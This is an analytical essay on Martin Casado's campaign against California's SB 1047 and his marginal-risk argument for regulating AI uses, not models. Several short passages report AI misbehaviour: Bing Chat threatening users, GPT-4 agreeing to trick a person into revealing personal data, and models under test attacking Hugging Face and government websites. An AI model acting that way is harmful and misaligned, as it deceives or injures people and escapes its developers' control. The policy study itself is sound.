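# Martin Casado's case against SB 1047 and AI regulation driven by existential risk

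## Casado, SB 1047 and the campaign against it

Martin Casado is a computer scientist and a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In 2024 he was a leading opponent of SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, a California bill that would have put safety duties on companies training the largest AI models. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Casado has since extended his case to AI regulation in general. He argues that AI should stay under existing software law until research shows what new risks it adds, that any new rules should govern what people do with AI rather than the models themselves, and that nobody has produced evidence for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future caused by AI.

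Casado came to the subject from computer security. According to a USENIX conference biography, *Martin Casado* (2016), he started at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on simulations for the Department of Defense, then worked with the intelligence community on networking and cybersecurity. At Stanford he developed software-defined networking, in which a central program, rather than each switch, controls how traffic moves through a network. *VMware Exec Martin Casado Joins Andreessen Horowitz* (Darrow, 2016) reported that his dissertation led to a company, Nicira. Andreessen (2016), in *Martin Casado*, recalled that a16z was Nicira's first institutional investor. VMware bought the company in 2012 for $1.26 billion, and Casado joined a16z in 2016. He now leads its infrastructure team, which had a stake in two AI companies, Cursor and OpenRouter, that found buyers within four days of each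 other in August 2026. Dotan (2026), in *A16z’s Martin Casado*, described the sale of Cursor, a coding tool, as the largest acquisition exit ever. OpenRouter returned more than fifty times the investment in two years.

### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and amended it several times, so a claim about the bill may be true of only some versions. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model, or trained it further on new data, had its own duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds,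 but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

The duties concerned "critical harms":

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime for a person
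- other grave harms of comparable severity

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would be tested for dangerous capabilities. The developer also had to publish a redacted version of the protocol. Before release, it had to assess the model and take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the bill protected employees who reported violations.

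Only the state Attorney General could sue over the safety duties. Penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. They applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, for which the bill required no such harm or threat.

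The bill had been considerably harsher in the spring. The California Legislature's April version had no $100 million floor and covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to match a 10^26-operation model of 2024. Executives had to certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Over the summer Wiener added the cost floor, and the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed deleting a much-criticised exemption procedure. The largest changes came on 15 August. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, these amendments removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, and limited civil penalties to violations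 that caused harm or imminent risk.

### The campaign

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, and few people in the technology industry noticed. a16z set out to draw their attention to it. On 6 June the firm's podcast *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024) urged listeners to read the bill and "spread the word". Two weeks later Anjney Midha, another general partner, asked Californians to call their Assembly members. His *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) makes several of the claims examined below. The startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter from founders the same month. Its head of public policy called it the voice of "Little Tech", according to the Politico report *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

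Midha described founders and investors as blindsided, and Casado later complained that the bill's backers had kept it secret until late in the process. Wiener (2024) gave a different account in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, his letter of 1 July to both firms. He pointed out that he had published a detailed outline in September 2023 and had approached Y Combinator that year. He asked both firms for amendments and wrote that he had received no detailed proposal from either. a16z (2024) answered on 2 August with fourteen pages from its chief legal officer, the most careful statement of the opponents' reading. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, an article written with the newsletter Transformer, reported that a16z had also worked in private, hiring one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraging senior politicians to speak against the bill.

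Members of Congress joined the opposition in August. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. Wiener called several of her points inaccurate in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). After the amendments of 15 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the text had improved but still found "substantial problems" in its basic design. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, and OpenAI also opposed the bill. Wiener's office replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. Anthropic (2024), the other leading laboratory to take a position, had offered in July to support the bill if Wiener amended it.

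Casado gave his fullest account of his own part in an interview recorded about a week after those amendments. The host, fellow a16z partner Sriram Krishnan, published it on the day of the Assembly vote as *SB 1047 passes the CA house* (2024) and introduced Casado as one of the people leading the opposition to the bill. Casado had attended Senator Chuck Schumer's AI hearings in Washington and concluded that opposing the California bill was the best use of his time. He said a16z's founders had not told him to do it and called it "100% a personal issue".

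Casado said his opposition to SB 1047 went back to his student days in the 1990s, when the US government restricted the export of strong encryption and lawmakers argued over how to control the early internet. He describes himself as a moderate Democrat with no taste for politics, but he became active then because he thought the restrictions would stifle software. He thinks those fights ended in a sound legal settlement and that SB 1047 showed people had forgotten its lessons. He knows that settlement first-hand, having helped teach a Stanford course on cybersecurity policy with William Perry, Bill Clinton's Secretary of Defense. This history explains his conviction, but it does not establish that AI resembles the software of the 1990s closely enough for the same lessons to apply, and most of his case depends on that resemblance.

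Casado named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, as supporters of the bill. As opponents he listed Yann LeCun of Meta, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng of Stanford, and the California Democrats Pelosi, Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. He stressed that most of the supporters lived outside California and would not have to live with the result, though he had to make an exception for LeCun, who does not live there either. Where the supporters live is relevant to who should have a say in the state's laws, but not to whether Hinton and Bengio are right about the danger. Casado also said that very few voices favoured the bill. After the interview, over a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic backed it, by Lovely's count.

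To explain where the bill came from, Casado borrowed a phrase that his colleague Marc Andreessen likes, "Baptists and bootleggers". The phrase comes from the economics of regulation. Baptists wanted Sunday bans on alcohol for moral reasons, bootleggers wanted them because they were good for business, and together they got the law passed. Casado's Baptists are sincere believers in existential risk. He traces their ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he says he loves but regards as a thought experiment that doesn't describe any actual system. He traces their money to donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Goldman (2024) supports some of this, noting in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that the Center for AI Safety, led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, had funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties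 to the effective altruism movement.

The bootleggers are harder to identify. When asked about them, Casado named no company that stood to profit, only Wiener, whom he accused of a "political gambit". OpenAI and much of Big Tech opposed the bill, and Anthropic's support was conditional, although the big laboratories were the obvious candidates because they could afford compliance costs that might ruin a rival. Casado thought any legal standard built on best practice would favor Anthropic, since the company that spends most on safety would end up defining it. The final text gives this argument some support, because courts could consider whether a developer's protocol was inferior to those of comparable developers, though it made that factor "relevant but not conclusive". Wiener's account of the bill's origins includes no bootleggers. He told Lawfare that it grew out of conversations with people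 who worried that the state was relying on non-binding pledges from AI companies.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, without regard to whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. Casado had been making the complaint about size for weeks. But Newsom did not dispute that catastrophic risks called for safety rules, so the rest of his message lends less support to the view that existing law is enough.

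### What the text said

The campaign relied on several claims that the bill's supporters called false. Some were false, some described an earlier draft, and one or two concerned real faults that Wiener then fixed.

Midha wrote in June that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the listed harms. The National Venture Capital Association made a similar claim in August, objecting to certifying a model as "entirely free of potential hazards" (NVCA 2024). Lovely replied that the bill had only ever required reasonable assurance, and that the version current when Midha wrote specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". a16z quoted the same words in its August letter and made the more modest complaint that developers had no guidance on how far short of certainty they could stop.

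Lovely's "only ever" is slightly too strong. Under the April text, a developer could escape most duties by showing that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, even after outsiders had modified it. The safety protocol for other covered models had to name tests that met the same standard. A nervous lawyer might well have read that as close to requiring proof. But the exemption was optional, and a developer whose model had a hazardous capability could still go ahead if its safeguards were sufficient to prevent critical harm. By the end the standard was reasonable care, the ordinary measure in negligence law, and as Zvi Mowshowitz put it in *Guide to SB 1047*, nobody had to "prove" anything. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, also sympathetic to the bill, conceded that an aggressive court might still read it too strictly. In August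 Casado did not repeat his firm's claim but described the duty, fairly enough, as one to follow best practices.

The claim about prison came from Y Combinator, whose letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false of every version of the bill. Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, and that a wrong prediction about a model is not a lie. a16z had sometimes been more careful. Its June article tied the risk of jail to misrepresenting a model's capabilities, although Midha also spoke of founders risking "jail time" to advance the state of the art. In its August letter, the firm accepted that perjury requires wilfulness but objected that executives would have to swear to estimates of the "nature and magnitude" of harms that had never happened. It predicted that they would worry about what to include,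 and that their lawyers would list every conceivable risk until the document was useless to the regulator. That problem seems to me too familiar from financial disclosure to dismiss, but it concerns chilled behaviour and useless paperwork rather than jail for honest mistakes. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

The shutdown duty caused the most alarm, because a developer cannot switch off an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Opponents called the provision a "kill switch" that could amount to a ban on open-source AI, and Fei-Fei Li repeated the warning in Fortune. Wiener replied that the duty had never applied to copies outside the developer's control and that he had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". a16z's objection had merit under the July text, because, as its lawyers noticed, the words "controlled by a developer" limited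 the duty for modified versions of a model but not for the model itself. The final text resolved this by applying those words to both.

Casado's own worry about open-weight models was liability, which the amendments did not eliminate. The bill still required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models posed no unreasonable risk, and to account in their tests for people removing the safeguards. A company that publishes its weights has few ways to prevent such removal. The bill excluded harms to which the original model had not materially contributed, so releasing a model with no dangerous capability carried little legal risk. Openly releasing a model that did have one would have been hard to defend, which supporters could reasonably regard as the purpose of the bill.

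Casado, a16z and Y Combinator argued that the bill would hit startups. Wiener pointed to its $100 million floor. Casado replied that $100 million "is not a lot" in AI, that he worked with private companies planning training runs of that size, and that nobody knew how to count the money. Midha asked whether salaries and data would be included. Under the final text, only computing power counted, at market prices. The text is less clear on whether the costs of several runs toward one model add up, which Casado had also asked. His example was a startup that has raised $130 million and spent 80 percent of it on chips over five years. It would cross the threshold only if nearly all that computing went into a single model and that model also passed 10^26 operations.

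a16z's letter contains a plainer mistake. It counted three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, among them Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, as a sign of how quickly the bill would spread. But that threshold measured the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, and these companies had trained their models from scratch. The letter was on firmer ground in objecting that the July text set no minimum for some modified copies. The final definition of "developer" left small modifiers without duties. What remains of the startup argument is indirect: a few very well-funded young companies would have come under the bill, and many others build on free models that Meta or Google might have become slower to release.

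Wiener made errors too. He told the two firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But Calvin's summary of the August amendments lists as a change the limit on penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, so the July bill cannot have contained that limit. Wiener also wrote that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. a16z objected that the text contained no such clause, and the final version has none either.

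### Casado's stake in the outcome

By August 2024 a16z's funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, several of which had raised more than $100 million to train models. The firm offered these figures as proof that the bill would cover startups, but the more startups it covered, the more a16z stood to lose. Some of the people Casado presented as independent shared this financial interest. Lovely pointed out that Li's article did not disclose a16z's investment in her company. He also faulted the firm for an earlier claim about how AI models work, which Casado had since retracted.

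Casado's position at a16z doesn't make his reading of the bill wrong, and anyone can check it against the text. His position matters more for evidence that only he could supply, such as his report that every founder he had spoken to opposed the bill, because founders who want a16z's money have reasons to agree with a16z. Casado was fairly open about this problem. He called his own view of the $100 million floor "biased" during the August interview, and in December he went further. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) quotes him as saying that a venture capitalist should have a voice but "should not drive the conversation", and that he had been driving it over SB 1047. He hoped academics and technologists would take over. Six days later a16z posted his essay *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), which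 proposes that lawmakers depart from existing software rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what computer systems already pose.

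## Marginal risk as a test for new AI rules

Casado defines marginal risk as "a new class of risk, introduced by a new technology", which requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". This definition is unusual because "marginal" normally means additional. Researchers who discuss the marginal risk of AI mostly ask how much harm it adds, whether or not the harm is of a new kind.

Casado is not entirely consistent about this. Later in the essay he writes of AI's marginal risks "relative to existing computer systems", which could refer to the amount of risk. He had been more precise in August, when he told Sriram Krishnan that the paradigm shift had to be in the risk, not the technology. Venture capitalists constantly see new technologies, he said, without anyone writing new regulations for them. To justify new rules, AI would have to change "what you can do relative to software connected to a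 network".

### Other meanings of the phrase

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use "marginal risk" to mean how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older tools such as web search already allow. They proposed analysing each threat in six steps: describe the threat and who would carry it out, establish how much of it happens already, list the existing defences, look for evidence of what the models add, consider how easily new defences could counter the threat, and state the remaining assumptions. Only one of the seven published risk analyses they checked covered all six steps.

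They then applied the method to two threats. They judged that open-weight models added little risk of attackers finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They made that judgment in February 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. For faked sexual images of real people, they judged the added risk considerable. This kind of danger was not new, since people had made such images with Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned model let anyone with a laptop produce them. Casado's definition would not count that increase in risk.

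Developers can also use "marginal risk" more narrowly, to mean the risk one company adds when others are already building the same thing. A company might reason that releasing its model changes little because three rivals already sell one just as capable. That reasoning concerns a company's decision, whereas Casado is asking what a legislature should do about a technology.

### The argument

As a set of premises, Casado's case looks like this:

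1. Governments already regulate software, and AI is software.
2. New rules on top of that regime need a demonstrated new class of risk.
3. Nobody has demonstrated one for AI.
4. So existing law should stand while researchers study AI's marginal risk.

Casado defended the first premise in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, a podcast debate with its host, Nathan Labenz, who had helped test GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour. Casado said that cars, aircraft and medical devices are full of software, and that the definitions of AI in proposed laws were so broad that they would cover any non-trivial program. Labenz replied that those industries test and verify their products to a standard, and that no such standards existed for AI systems. Both were right, because a regulator who approves medical devices can examine the AI inside one, but a general-purpose model belongs to no regulated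 industry until somebody builds it into a product. Casado was willing to fill gaps in software law, as part of the long-running discussion about software.

The second premise is about who bears the burden of proof, which depends on how much harm waiting could do. Casado thinks acting too early is harmful, because AI already drives more safely than people and diagnoses better than doctors, and because misdirected rules waste effort that could go into security. Waiting for the first demonstration of a new danger is reasonable if that demonstration is likely to be small, as with early computer viruses, but if it might be a catastrophe, waiting could do far more harm than a premature rule. Casado, who once worked on nuclear weapons, accepts an exception. He told Labenz that he would favour acting on any single mechanism with "massive destructive power" if someone had shown that it was more than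 a thought experiment.

The essay supports its third premise with two false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". And deepfakes did not visibly swing the 2024 presidential election. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who set out at the time, as Google's representative, to argue that OpenAI was being unreasonable, agrees that GPT-2 harmed nobody. But he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, because GPT-2 was too incompetent to do damage and the people who worried about its successors had the better argument. The GPT-2 example therefore counts against one alarm but doesn't tell us much about later models. Casado makes a separate claim about those models, and the events of 2025 and 2026 are directly relevant to it.

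The conclusion is softer in conversation than in print. In August, Casado said he would fund a lot of research on marginal risk. If the research might not catch up in time, "which may be the case", he said he would start regulating particular applications, such as deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

### The internet precedent

Casado supports this approach mainly with the example of how the United States treated the early internet. He says people then had two good reasons to think they faced something new. The first was the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. The threat was real, and it could not have existed before networks. The second was what he calls asymmetry. Under the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, each side deterred the other because both had as much to lose. With networks, the United States became the most vulnerable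 country because it adopted the technology most eagerly.

Even so, Casado told The Cognitive Revolution, years of debate ended in a decision to regulate applications and industries and leave "the math and the computer science" alone. He credits that decision with much of the growth of the past twenty years. He saw no reason to treat AI more strictly, since it had not produced a new kind of attack or changed defence posture.

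Some of Casado's history is imprecise. He spoke of attacks that took out computers in hospitals, but Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* describes damage limited to researchers at government agencies, universities and a few companies, on a network that had no commercial traffic. This affects his standard of proof more than his argument. If a worm that mainly disrupted researchers counts as a demonstration, the test requires a new kind of attack but not great damage. The government's response also went beyond punishing misuse. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) recommended an interagency group as a focal point for internet security.

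After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and two other academic leaders for advice on AI policy, and their working group drew the opposite lesson from the same worm. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that the worm compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day, and that researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses well before. Robert Morris, the graduate student who wrote it, was convicted under a 1986 computer fraud law, which fits Casado's view that existing law can deal with wrongdoers. But the weaknesses remained, and became harder to fix as the network turned commercial. The report puts consumers' losses today at between 0.9 and 4.1 percent of GDP a year. Casado told Labenz that anyone who thought the original decision wrong was free to reopen it, which is roughly what the working group did.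 Neither side can show how the internet would have grown under stricter early security rules.

The precedent is also a problem for Casado's test. By his account the internet met the test because it introduced a new class of attack and changed defence posture, yet the United States declined to regulate the technology itself. So demonstrating a marginal risk would not be enough to justify rules on AI models. It would only raise the question of new law, and the kind of law would depend on his separate claim that law should govern uses.

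### A scam call, with and without AI

Casado told Labenz that while he was in Japan, someone called his parents in a slightly muffled voice that sounded like his and said he was in prison. His father was about to leave the house with $10,000 when Casado's mother reached her son by phone. Casado posted about the call as a deepfake, but when he filed a police report, the police told him that they knew the gang and that a person had imitated him by muffling his own voice, without any AI. Casado concluded that people credit AI with powers that criminals already have, and he said that even an AI that did the same thing would not be a paradigm shift.

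The story shows that the trick needs no AI and that even an expert can blame AI wrongly. It leaves out cost. Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that a gang spends $10,000 a month on calls, that one call in 500 succeeds, and that each success brings in $10,000:

| Invented example | Human caller | Voice-cloning system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per call | $10 | $0.10 |
| Calls per month | 1,000 | 100,000 |
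| Victims per month | 2 | 200 |
| Money taken | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Success rate needed to break even | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The test could be whether the danger is new in kind or how much harm the technology adds. These scams are not a new kind of danger, because the crime is still fraud, the method is the same and the law already covers it. But they add a lot of harm, with a hundred times as many victims and a police unit that can investigate only twenty cases a month. The lower break-even rate also makes it worth calling people whom human scammers would have ignored. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this kind of risk, warning that the volume of AI-generated child sexual abuse material may overwhelm the police. Lawmakers would still have to decide how to respond to a large increase, and banks that delay unusual withdrawals might stop more of these scams than any duty on AI developers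 would.

Casado allowed that if such scams did spread, people might conclude that existing safeguards were not enough. He objected to acting before that happened. Asymmetry was also a matter of degree, since a country became more vulnerable the more it relied on networks. If asymmetry counted as a new class of risk, then a large enough change in quantity can count too, though Casado does not say how large.

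### Objections to the test

Labenz suggested that AI differs from earlier software because developers train models instead of engineering them. He said that even at release, developers have no robust account of what a model can do. Casado answered that nobody had understood the internet either. The engineers who designed its traffic rules feared that computers would all back off and retry at the same moment and bring down the whole network. Nor could anyone predict what it would mean to put children, businesses or power stations online.

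This is a good answer to the claim that unpredictability is new, but Casado and Labenz were talking about different kinds of ignorance. Internet engineers could read the rules they had written but couldn't foresee how machines and people would behave together under them. The developer of a model doesn't know what the model itself can do until somebody tests it. When they discussed hidden backdoors, Casado replied that no general method can determine what a compiled program will do either. Labenz said that is why people avoid running programs from strangers. Labenz's objection doesn't affect Casado's definition, but it weakens the premise that AI has shown no new risk, because the lack of a demonstrated danger partly reflects how hard anyone has looked.

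*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado's essay and develops this point. The paper does not oppose using evidence, but it argues that the existing evidence is skewed, so policy that relies on it will neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company patched it and never published an account of the causes. Some harms are hard to measure, and much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect or from academics they have funded. A record without disasters can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before its crew was killed on the tenth.

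Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Applied to Casado, this comparison is the weakest part of their case. Tobacco companies publicly disputed a harm they had privately confirmed. Casper and colleagues show that AI companies have a motive to do the same, but not that any of them has hidden comparable findings. The California working group uses the same history but says it does not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

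In their stronger argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Thin evidence may be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because governments get better evidence through such rules. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures that governments can adopt without assuming that any particular danger is real. These include registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess their risks, documenting security, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

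This objection applies to Casado's own version of marginal risk. Under his wording, lawmakers can't depart from existing law until researchers understand the risk, even to adopt rules that would help them understand it. SB 1047 included such rules, and he could have accepted its reporting duties while opposing its limits on releasing models. He told Labenz that he fully supported companies' voluntary safety policies and objected to regulators imposing restrictions on startups and academics. But under voluntary policies, companies can choose what to disclose. In response to concerns about the burden of regulation, Casper and colleagues say that leading developers have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures. This addresses the concern better for large companies than for small ones.

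Another objection is that a marginal risk test excuses each developer individually. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten companies each release a model with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 percent. A developer might answer that the risks overlap, so holding back its own model would achieve little while equally capable models remained on sale. That may be true, but it supports a rule that binds all ten companies.

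The criticism concerns a company that compares itself with its rivals. Casado compares AI as a whole with earlier software, so in his test the ten models would count together. The criticism applies to him only if the baseline moves. His essay refers to "existing computer systems", which now include many AI models. If each generation becomes the standard for judging the next, a long series of small increases in risk could add up to a serious danger without any one release looking like a new class of risk. Casado could avoid this by fixing the baseline at software that predates these models.

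### The academics Casado relies on

The essay credits "top AI academics" with the idea of focusing on marginal risk but doesn't name them. In August, Casado had named Dawn Song and Ion Stoica of Berkeley, and said Song thought it was too early for policy. A month later both joined Li and fourteen other researchers in a public proposal, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). The proposal agrees with Casado on a good deal. It calls for researchers to compare AI with existing technologies such as search engines, describes current understanding as quite limited, and warns that significant legislation without a clear grasp of the risks may do more harm than good.

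But they demand strong evidence only for "highly committal policy", while Casado demands it for any departure from existing rules. They write that transparency requirements for advanced models would help researchers analyse risk, and that a registry of capable models might help too. They want laboratories to test for dangerous capabilities and somebody to collect reports of harm after release, to give society early warning of the "significantly more powerful and risky" models they expect soon. Casado is also enthusiastic about research, but he doesn't ask for disclosure or monitoring in his essay.

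They also propose a blueprint that would match possible findings, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses agreed in advance. Casado says that evidence should come first, but he doesn't say which evidence would justify which rule. Casper and colleagues find the proposal too vague as well, since nobody could tell when its milestones had been met. They also complain that five of its seventeen authors, including Li, had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

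The California working group, which Li co-led, became more specific in its June 2025 report. In it, Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which they define as risk beyond the levels society is used to from earlier technology. This definition depends on the amount of risk, so the scam in the invented example could qualify. They also accept simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, in addition to observed harm. They note that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. Casado would accept that about nuclear weapons, because their mechanism is well understood, but he doubts that forecasts about AI rest on anything as solid.

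The group recommended that developers publish more about their training data, safety practices, security and pre-release testing. It also called for whistleblower protection, legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm once models are in use. The group thought existing regulators could deal with some of the reported problems without new powers over AI, which is close to Casado's position. It took no position on any particular bill, but several of its recommendations resemble duties in SB 1047, which Li had opposed.

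## Regulating uses or regulating models

If research into marginal risk comes too late, Casado's fallback is to regulate particular applications and leave the rest to existing software law. He told Sriram that deepfakes could do political and social damage, that lawmakers should make any use of AI for child sexual abuse material "totally illegal", and that privacy law might need to cover personal data a model could reveal. He pointed out that none of these problems depends on a model's size.

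The privacy example fits his scheme less well than the other two. Publishing a deepfake is a use of a model, but if a model can recite a stranger's medical records, the problem began when a company trained it on them. The obvious remedies are to leave the records out of the training data or to test whether the model repeats them, and both are duties on the developer.

Casado has two main reasons for regulating uses rather than models. The first is precedent. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) gave a16z's version of this argument, which is that no single law regulates how computers are built, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. The second is that AI is hard to define. On the a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), Casado argued that rules on development force lawmakers to describe the system they are regulating, and that these rules end up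 full of loopholes because nobody has a lasting definition of AI. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, added that a law written around language models would be irrelevant within about a generation of models.

That is a fair complaint about definitions in words, but a compute threshold partly avoids it, because anyone can count operations without defining AI. "Use" is also hard to define. In the same conversation, Casado classed social media as a use of the internet. By that reasoning, ChatGPT is a use of a language model, and a language model is a use of computers. How much a use-level law may regulate therefore depends on which layer one treats as the basic tool.

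### Databases, scanners and guns

Casado treats the general-purpose model as a basic tool, like a database. On The Cognitive Revolution, he gave a rule of thumb that developers of general systems should not be held responsible for misuse unless they trained the system for malicious ends. He drew the rule from computer security, where Nmap scans networks for machines and open connections, and Metasploit can exploit the weaknesses it finds. Criminals used such tools, and people argued for years about whether to blame the makers. Casado said the authorities eventually pursued the criminals, and defenders built companies on the tools. He considers his rule stricter than this precedent, because programmers could publish a tool built for breaking into computers without being liable, whereas he would act against anyone who deliberately trained a model for crime.

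The precedent shows that a dangerous tool can still help defenders more than attackers. It applies less well to AI models that can supply some of the skill a criminal would otherwise need. A scanner does what its author programmed, and its user has to know what to do with the results, whereas a model can write a persuasive message and adapt to the reply.

Casado also remarked that the United States doesn't even hold gun makers liable. Labenz answered that the country is an outlier there. Another problem with the example is that much of gun makers' protection comes from a special statute that Congress passed in 2005. Under ordinary negligence law, a careless manufacturer can be held liable, and a careless AI developer might be too. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, ask for a rule that open-source developers "should not be held liable for downstream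 misuse". If courts would otherwise find some of those developers negligent, that rule would change existing law, which Casado says lawmakers shouldn't do without evidence.

### Hard cases

Labenz had tested an early version of GPT-4 by telling it to trick a person into revealing their mother's maiden name. It complied, and so did several later versions. He asked whether Meta should bear any responsibility if it published an open-weight model without training it to refuse such requests and someone was harmed. Casado said no. His rule therefore treats a developer who skipped an easy safeguard the same as one who took care. In its favour, people can strip refusals out of an open-weight model, so requiring them would stop lazy criminals more than determined ones.

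A model trained for crime is an easier case, and Casado would hold its developer responsible. But when Perault offered "Fraud GPT" in January 2026 as an example of harmful development, Casado said that even this would count as use. Under either label, the law would be acting against someone for building a model. The test also depends on purpose, which developers can disguise. For example, a company could sell the same phishing model to employers for staff training.

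Labenz then described services whose AI agents phone strangers and hold whole conversations to achieve a customer's goal. He said he would be at fault if he told one to scam somebody, and asked whether the company would be too. "Why not the telephone company?" Casado asked. Labenz replied that the law has to draw a line somewhere, and that a company selling an autonomous system should make sure it refuses "egregiously criminal requests". Casado called that "totally fair".

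He then restated the concession more narrowly. He would intervene where a company had done nearly all the work of a crime and crime was the product's primary use. Labenz's version would allow intervention against a service that mostly books appointments but also agrees to impersonate a customer's jailed son, while this narrower one would not.

Taken at face value, Casado accepted a substantial duty. The provider would have to decide which requests are plainly criminal, test whether its agent refuses them when customers disguise them, and probably watch for people who get around the refusals. It would have to do this before anyone had lost money. The duty resembles the reasonable care SB 1047 required, applied to smaller harms and to many more companies. It is justified because the provider runs the system and can cut a customer off, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do.

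Ramaswamy and Perault divide responsibility similarly, arguing that the company that brings a product to customers will usually be to blame. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both build models and sell access to them, so the duty would fall on the largest developers anyway. Perault asked Casado about such companies, but he did not say what OpenAI would owe the public for ChatGPT.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that rules target use cases and impact, and also follow the entire chain of risk behind each use. For scam calls, that chain would run from the model's developer through the calling service to the victim's bank. This approach would keep Casado's emphasis on regulating uses without his boundary between uses and models.

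Use-level rules are weakest when a model does harm before it has any users. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point to the summer of 2026, when models that AI companies were still testing attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as well as government websites in the United States and Australia, though no customer had misused the models. Casado could answer that a company running a test is itself a user and must pay for the damage it does to outsiders. That may well settle who pays, but it doesn't oblige the company to contain the model beforehand, and MacCarthy and Beier doubt that companies will slow down on their own, because each fears a rival will pull ahead.

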